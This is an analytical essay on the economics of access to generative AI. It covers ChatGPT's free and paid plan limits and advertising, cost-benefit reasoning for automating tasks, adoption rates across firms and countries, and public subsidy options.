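Companies learn how many people will pay only after the free offers end. OpenAI moved to earn money from its Indian users before then. In late August 2026, when many of the free years still had months left, it announced that it would show advertisements to Indian users of both Free and Go, as Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reported.

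Employers pay for many other people's AI through office software. Microsoft, for example, includes everyday AI features in its Copilot fee. OpenAI does the reverse for public agencies in California, which pay no monthly fee per user for ChatGPT Enterprise and get half off their usage, according to EconoTimes. Unlike individuals on the free plan, who pay nothing to chat, these agencies are still charged for what their staff do with it.

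### Investors' money and training data

If advertising and subscriptions fall short, investors make up the difference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. A person familiar with its finances put its balance sheet at $130 billion, which would last almost three years at that rate. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and valuation it wanted.

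At 9 cents a user, free text chat would make up about 2 per cent of that $45 billion gap, so OpenAI would have little reason to end it even if its investors lost patience. Free images, voice and agents would be more obvious cuts. Google and Meta are in a stronger position because they can pay for free AI with profits from their existing advertising businesses.

Free conversations can also be useful as training data. According to Engadget, OpenAI uses free accounts for model training by default unless users turn this off in their settings. Suppose a company would pay $10 for a question its model gets wrong, and one free message in 10,000 supplies one. Each message is then worth a tenth of a cent on average, and the 60 messages are worth 6 cents, two-thirds of what the user costs.

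Those figures are invented, and OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones. One more message is presumably worth less as training data once a company has billions of similar ones. Collecting training data is a reason to have many free users, but a weak reason to let each of them send more messages.

### Limits in place of prices

A seller that doesn't charge for use has to limit it in some other way, and the oldest method is a cap on messages. ChatGPT's free plan no longer has a cap for ordinary text, although OpenAI still steps in if use looks abusive or automated. OpenAI can afford this because people can only read so fast, which limits how much it costs to serve someone who is chatting.

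OpenAI still limits free use of the features that cost more to run. Free users can upload three files a day. A student who wants to summarise 20 lecture handouts the night before an exam can upload only three, while someone with no files to upload leaves the allowance unused. Charging a cent for each extra file would serve the student better, but OpenAI would have to collect a payment of only 17 cents.

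Limiting the length of a conversation also saves money, though less visibly, because the model rereads the earlier messages each time it answers. *ChatGPT Limits 2026* (Leviim, 2026) lists a limit of 27,000 tokens for free chats and 128,000 for chats on the Pro plans. At $1 per million tokens, rereading a full conversation costs 2.7 cents on the free plan, 18 times the cost of the 1,500-token message in the example, and 12.8 cents on a Pro plan. Caching lowers both costs. A free user whose chat is full can start a new one with a summary of the old one or, in some cases, upgrade and carry on.

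Sellers also send people to smaller or older models. Since 9 October, Google has sent most free Gemini prompts to Flash-Lite, and free users can't override the choice. Subscribers to ChatGPT's $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro drop to an older model.

Slower service saves money too, and OpenAI's price page lists free image generation as "limited and slower". Free use also costs less at quiet times of day. A month of free chat would cost about a fifth of a cent on an otherwise idle server, at the 2 cents per million tokens worked out earlier. OpenAI warns that it may lower upload limits at peak hours, when a free user's request could delay a subscriber's.

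Users notice some of these methods more easily than others. A user who runs out of uploads sees a message about it, but one whose question went to a weaker model sees only an answer and may not be able to tell that a stronger model would have given a better one.

### Free and paid ChatGPT in October 2026

Leviim, whose company sells a browser add-on for ChatGPT, compiled the limits of each plan from OpenAI's pages and last reviewed them on 28 October.

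| | Free | Go ($8 in the US) | Plus ($20) | Pro ($100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text chats | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Model for harder questions | Luna, the smallest | Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, some GPT-6 Pro |
| Voice, per 24 hours | Limited, smaller model | 3 hours, smaller model | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| File uploads | 3 a day | Up to 80 in 3 hours | Up to 80 in 3 hours | Up to 80 in 3 hours |
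| Conversation length, in tokens | 27,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 | 128,000 |
| File storage | 500 MB | 4 GB | 20 GB | 100 GB |
| Advertisements | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Leviim lists GPT-6 Luna as the free model, but OpenAI's help page still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna in late November. OpenAI doesn't publish how much a Plus subscriber can use GPT-6 Sol, so the table can't show how much more usage the $20 buys.

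Free accounts can use Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Work, its agent for office tasks, but only up to a limit that OpenAI doesn't publish. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model, in both agents. The free and paid plans differ little for somebody who mainly wants help with letters and recipes, but they differ a lot for somebody who wants a program written overnight.

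### What free users gain and give up

OpenAI justifies its free plan by saying that it reaches people who can't or won't subscribe. Fidji Simo, the executive who announced the advertisements, wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that who gets access to capable AI will determine whether it widens opportunity or reinforces existing divides. She argued that advertisements would let more people use AI with fewer limits.

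Later events mostly support her. Seven months later free users could chat without a cap, and by OpenAI's account the model they used performed about as well as the best model of a year before. Paid features also reach free users as they become cheaper to run. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT memory system to American subscribers. It planned to extend the system to free users after a roughly fivefold cut in the computing needed to serve them, according to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026).

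Critics of this arrangement can point out that free users give up their attention and data in exchange. OpenAI promises that advertisers won't influence answers and that it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. But longer and more frequent conversations give it more places to put advertisements, and its revenue in November was about 20 per cent below its own expectations, which makes the second promise harder to keep. Such a promise is also harder to keep when advertising makes up 40 per cent of revenue than when it makes up 4 per cent.

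The other complaint is that free users get a second-class service. In February they had the same basic chat model as subscribers, but only for ten messages at a time. Since August they have had unlimited messages from the smallest model, Luna. Most of them are probably better off, and Luna may well give better answers than the February model did. But a tenant who asks three questions a month about his lease would never have reached the old cap, and he would be better served now by three answers from Sol, a larger model.

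Fixing that would cost little, since three such messages would cost 6 cents at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Agents are a harder problem, because at 17 cents a month, advertising would take two and a half years to pay for one $5 task.

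## Which people, firms and countries adopt AI when use costs money

Most of the world can chat with an AI model for free, yet only 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026. Price therefore can't fully explain why some people use AI and others don't. It matters much more for some tasks than for others.

### When a task is worth handing to a model

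A person or company gains by giving a task to a model when

*V* > *T* + *C* + *S*/*N*

*V* is the value of the finished task or the price a person would charge to do it, whichever is lower. *T* is the cost of the tokens, including those used in failed attempts, and *C* is the cost of checking and correcting the result. *S* is the one-off setup cost, such as connecting the model to the company's records and training staff, and *N* is the number of times the company will do the task.

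Suppose an insurer pays someone $30 an hour to assess claims for broken phones. Each claim takes ten minutes, so it costs $5 to assess. A model could assess the claims instead, and someone would spend four minutes checking each result. Setting up the model would cost $6,000.

| Case | Tokens | Checking | Setup per claim | Total | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 claims, model reads each one once | $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $2.70 | Model |
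| The same, but checking takes nine minutes | $0.10 | $4.50 | $0.60 | $5.20 | Person |
| Only 1,000 claims | $0.10 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $8.10 | Person |
| 10,000 claims, an agent investigates each one | $4.00 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $6.60 | Person |
| The same agent at half the token price | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $4.60 | Model |

In the second and third cases, the insurer would keep its assessor even if tokens were free. Only the agent is expensive enough for the token price to determine whether the insurer keeps its assessor.

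AI costs less than paying a person for some real tasks and more for others. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kind of work that researchers pay online participants to do. The two most accurate models got 82.5 per cent of the answers right for less than 25 cents a task, and a small Google model got 78 per cent right for 3 cents. All three cost less than paying a person.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on a much longer task, proving that pieces of system software behave correctly. In its hardest comparison, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $10.80 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $52, although Opus's price per input token was only 1.67 times as high. Opus used more than $500 of tokens on one proof and stopped without finishing it. Because a computer checks the finished proof, *C* is close to zero and tokens make up most of the cost.

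Automatic checking can also make a cheap model the better choice. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tested how well models repair faulty files that configure cloud computers. Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, repaired 78.6 per cent of the files, at 0.2 cents per successful repair, when software checked each attempt and sent failures back. Opus 4.6 without those checks repaired 61.4 per cent, at 2.9 cents. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each failure, the failures cost an average of $1.07 per file with Maverick and $1.93 with Opus, while the difference in token cost is under 3 cents.

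### From computer vision to language models

*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT, examined which visual tasks, such as inspecting products, American companies could profitably hand to computer vision. One example was a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6 per cent of their time, so a system that did all of it would save roughly $14,000 a year, less than the system would cost. Across the economy, the tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23 per cent of the wages that companies paid for visual tasks.

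A vision system had to learn each company's own task, which made *S* large. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how that cost varies across more than 420 job tasks. For example, inspecting 20 items that either work or don't takes 20 simple judgements, while identifying an animal takes one judgement among perhaps 500 species. The estimates are rough because they start from a language model's answers.

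Language models arrive already trained, and the developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, which is why Svanberg and colleagues had expected selling AI as a service to speed up adoption. The customer's remaining cost is mostly the staff time spent checking the output. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) simulated security teams that use language models to sort through alerts, and found that reducing the share of the analyst's time the task still needed did the most to turn a loss into a profit. Paying more for a model didn't help much, since price and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). Teams that bought their own chips usually lost money, because they had too few alerts to cover the fixed cost.

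### American businesses and workers

The best regular count of business use comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 employers every two weeks about whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The latest figure, published in early December 2026, is 25.0 per cent of establishments, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. He reports that another 28.2 per cent expect to use AI within six months, but the two groups probably overlap, because the survey's measure of expected use normally includes firms that already use it.

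Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm that used a chatbot for its emails could answer no. Earlier figures, which were around 12 per cent even for the largest firms, aren't comparable with later ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 for each size of firm.

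| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

Large firms do each task more often, which lowers *S*/*N*, and they are more likely to employ someone who can set a model up. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine, which suggests that the monthly fee is not the main obstacle. A plumber who works alone can start using a chatbot without asking anybody.

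AI use varies widely between industries. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7 per cent of information businesses and 33.9 per cent of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May, compared with about 14 per cent of retailers. By December the rate in computing and publishing had passed 60 per cent, according to Lichtenberg.

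Other surveys give much higher totals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms were using AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Part of the difference is that the Census figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, a response rate of around 10 per cent. It finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

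Light use explains much of the rest. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. European Central Bank research found that 70 per cent of surveyed firms used AI but only 7 per cent of euro-area firms used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026).

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 per cent used it daily. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a different survey, in which the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 41 per cent in November 2025.

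Few firms that don't use AI give its price as a reason. The Independent Tribune, a North Carolina newspaper, reports that among the state's businesses with no plans to use AI in the following six months, about 63 per cent said it didn't apply to their work, 22 per cent cited a lack of knowledge, and 22 per cent cited worries about privacy or security. Only 7 per cent named cost. Businesses could give more than one reason. The state's overall results are close to the national ones.

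These answers probably understate the role of cost. A business that has never tried an agent doesn't know what it would pay for one, and some firms may answer "not applicable" because setting up AI would be too much trouble for what it would save. The survey also doesn't measure how much AI a firm would use if it were cheaper. In Ramp's October figures, the top 1 per cent of firms spent 625 times as much per employee as the median firm, but the Census counts each firm as one user.

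The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use its Claude models, found that businesses using Claude through their own software used it about 0.3 per cent less for tasks that cost 1 per cent more. This response is weak, but expensive tasks are often the valuable ones, which would hide some of the effect of price.

### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft estimates AI use in 147 economies from anonymous data on devices that run its software, adjusted for each country's device mix and internet access. It counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has little data.

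The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from a Thai news report, RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). Microsoft uses "Global North" for wealthy industrial countries and "Global South" for all others.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South as a share of North |
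|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft describes the divide in AI use between the Global North and South as widening, and the gap in percentage points did grow by more than a quarter. But use rose by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South, so the South has stayed at a little over half the North's level. The same figures can therefore be used to argue that poorer countries are falling behind or that they are keeping pace.

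Richer countries generally use more AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which explains Microsoft's method, found a strong correlation between AI use and national income. The Anthropic Economic Index found that a country with 1 per cent more income per working-age person used Claude about 0.7 per cent more per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much.

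Some rich countries use AI much less than poorer ones. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.1 per cent of working-age people in Spain used AI, according to RYT9, compared with 33.0 per cent in the United States, which ranked 21st according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Average income in the United States is more than twice Spain's, and a $20 subscription costs about the same in both countries, so affordability doesn't explain the lower use in the United States.

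### What a subscription costs compared with income

A $20 monthly plan is far less affordable in lower-income countries. The table uses rounded World Bank figures for national income per person in 2023 and the monthly prices of ChatGPT's Plus ($20) and Pro ($100) plans.

| Country | Income per person, per month | $20 plan | $100 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6,700 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Brazil | $750 | 2.7% | 13% |
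| India | $210 | 10% | 48% |
| Nigeria | $160 | 13% | 63% |
| Malawi | $50 | 40% | 200% |

These averages include both children, who earn nothing, and the very rich, so a typical worker may earn more or less than the average. The UN's Broadband Commission aimed to bring the price of basic internet access below 2 per cent of monthly income per person. An AI subscription at $20 a month meets that standard only where average income is above $12,000 a year. ChatGPT Go, at about $4.50 a month in India, comes close to meeting it there.

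Paying by use can be easier for poor customers than a monthly plan. The chat user described earlier, whose use costs 9 cents a month, would pay 0.2 per cent of the average income in Malawi. Prepaid credit, which also charges by use, spread mobile phones in Africa among people who couldn't commit to a monthly contract. But a $5 agent task would still cost a tenth of an average month's income in Malawi, compared with less than a thousandth in the United States.

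### Separating price from everything else

Countries where people can't afford a subscription usually also have worse internet access, so a simple correlation between income and AI use doesn't isolate the effect of price. Figures in Microsoft's first-quarter report can be used to estimate the effect of internet access alone. About 90.1 per cent of people in the Global North are online, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's level of access, and people newly online took up AI at the same rate as those already online, 21.1 per cent of its people would use AI instead of 15.4 per cent, closing 47 per cent of the gap in AI use between North and South.

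The estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those who are online. The same report finds that 70.1 per cent of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2 per cent in the South. The two obstacles overlap heavily. Access to electricity differs less, at 98.1 per cent in the North and 88.9 per cent in the South.

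Even among people who are online, ChatGPT use differs widely between rich and poor countries. The World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* estimates that in mid-2025 about 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with under 6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. ChatGPT's free plan costs the same everywhere, so its price can't explain a gap this large, but the cost of mobile data, old phones and the language people speak might.

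Language is one of the better-supported explanations for why AI use differs between countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for models to learn from, used AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Models have since improved in other languages, including Korean and Japanese. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's model of early 2023 scored about 50 per cent in Japanese, 20 percentage points below its English score. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 80 per cent in Japanese, 9 points below its English score.

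The share of people using AI rose by 43 per cent in Korea, 34 per cent in Japan and 18 per cent worldwide between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes part of this growth to better models, and notes that use in Korea jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Token prices fell for everybody at once, so they don't explain why use grew so much faster in these two countries. National policies and a fashion for AI-generated pictures may have contributed.

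### Trials of free access

Researchers have also tested how people use AI when it is free. The clearest test of how price alone affects use is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a trial by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues with more than 7,000 office workers at 66 firms. Randomly chosen workers received an AI assistant built into the email and document programs they already used. In the second half of the six-month trial, the 80 per cent of them who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. The other fifth didn't use it, even though it was free and they had a good connection and a relevant job.

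In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners free access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), found no clear effect on average, but access widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 per cent better, and those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

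*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school students used Microsoft's Copilot after school for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The programme supplied computers, an internet connection and teachers along with the model, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

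None of these trials offered the same service at several prices, as the INDEX experiment did for internet access. They can show that free access isn't enough to get some people to use AI, but not how many more would use it at half the price.

### Whether metering widens the gap

People who worry about metering are mainly thinking of agents. Suppose an agent task costs $5 and saves two hours of work. An American who earns $40 an hour saves $80 of time, so the task is worth buying. An Indian who earns $1.25 an hour saves $2.50 of time and would lose money. The token price is the same in both countries, but it rules out the purchase only in India, because an hour of work is worth so much less there.

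By this argument, falling prices help less than they seem to. If the task's cost drops to $1, the Indian worker gains $1.50 and the American gains $79. The customers with the most money also move to each new model first, and the prices of flagship models have fallen much more slowly than those of small models. A company that can run a thousand agents at once may pull ahead of one that can afford only a chatbot, even though both appear as users in the adoption figures.

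The opposing argument starts from how quickly AI has spread. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history. In the survey reported by the Federal Reserve, half of American adults used generative AI outside work by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. Electricity reached half of American homes in the mid-1920s, more than 40 years after Edison's first power station.

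AI reached people through phones and internet connections they already had, whereas electricity companies had to run a wire to every house. Microsoft makes the same point, and estimates that nearly four billion people still lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they would need to use AI. AI is therefore spreading quickly among people who already have these technologies and slowly among everyone else.

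Still, expensive AI abilities soon become cheap. Free ChatGPT users now get a model about as good as the best of a year earlier, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the closed ones. If agents follow the same path, the $5 task should cost well under a dollar within a few years, and more of the world's workers would gain from it. Whether the delay matters depends on the use. A student who gets a good tutor a year late has lost a year of tutoring, while a company that adopts AI a year after a rival bidding for the same contracts may lose its customers to that rival.

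### Subsidies, public computers and national subscriptions

Governments have subsidised earlier technologies, such as telephone and internet access, for people who couldn't afford them. In the United States, the Lifeline programme has discounted telephone bills for poor households since 1985. It later added internet access, and its standard discount is $9.25 a month. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which began at the end of 2021, paid up to $30 a month towards a household's internet bill. About 23 million households had joined when its money ran out in 2024.

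The effect of such a subsidy depends on how many recipients would have paid anyway. The government spends $120 a month for each household it adds if a quarter of recipients would otherwise have gone without, and $60 if half would. In a survey by the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the programme, 68 per cent of participants said they previously had an unreliable connection or none. That works out at about $44 a month for each newly or better connected household, but the survey relied on people's own accounts and came out while the agency was asking Congress for more money.

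Many countries paid for rural telephones through universal service funds, financed by a levy on telephone companies' revenue. Their record is poor. In 2013 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, studied 64 such funds and found that more than a third had never paid out any money and that $11 billion was unspent. The GSMA had a reason to publicise these failures, because its members pay the levies.

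A 1 per cent levy on the combined annualised sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $150 billion on the higher estimate, would raise $1.5 billion a year. That would pay for a year of ordinary chat for 1.4 billion people, but companies already provide this free. It could instead pay for one $5 agent task each for 300 million people, so a fund financed this way would have to choose which agent tasks to support.

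Public computing limits spending to people who come in to use it. A 2010 study of American libraries found that about 77 million people, nearly a third of those aged 14 or over, had used a library's computers or wireless connection in the past year. A library with $500 a month for tokens could pay for a hundred $5 agent tasks, such as preparing a benefits appeal. That suits people who need an agent a few times a year, and a librarian could help them check the result. India has subsidised model development instead. Its government offers researchers and start-ups AI chips for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, under half the $2 assumed earlier for a rented chip. This makes it cheaper to build models for Indian languages, and the experience of Korea and Japan suggests that such models could raise use, but the subsidy doesn't cover what households pay to use AI.

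A government could also buy everybody a subscription. *The Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed giving the whole country ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That is about £29 a person, or a little over six weeks of the £20 monthly fee. OpenAI could presumably offer this discount because most people would barely use the plan. But much of the money would then buy access that nobody used, or replace subscriptions that people were already paying for. A national contract with one company would also make it harder for its rivals to compete, as Korinek and Vipra describe for flat subscriptions.

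Estonia chose a narrower scheme. In September 2025 it began giving about 20,000 secondary-school students access to AI tools, starting with a version of ChatGPT for education, and it also trained their teachers. At the full price of $20 a month per student, this would cost $4.8 million a year, which a small country can afford.
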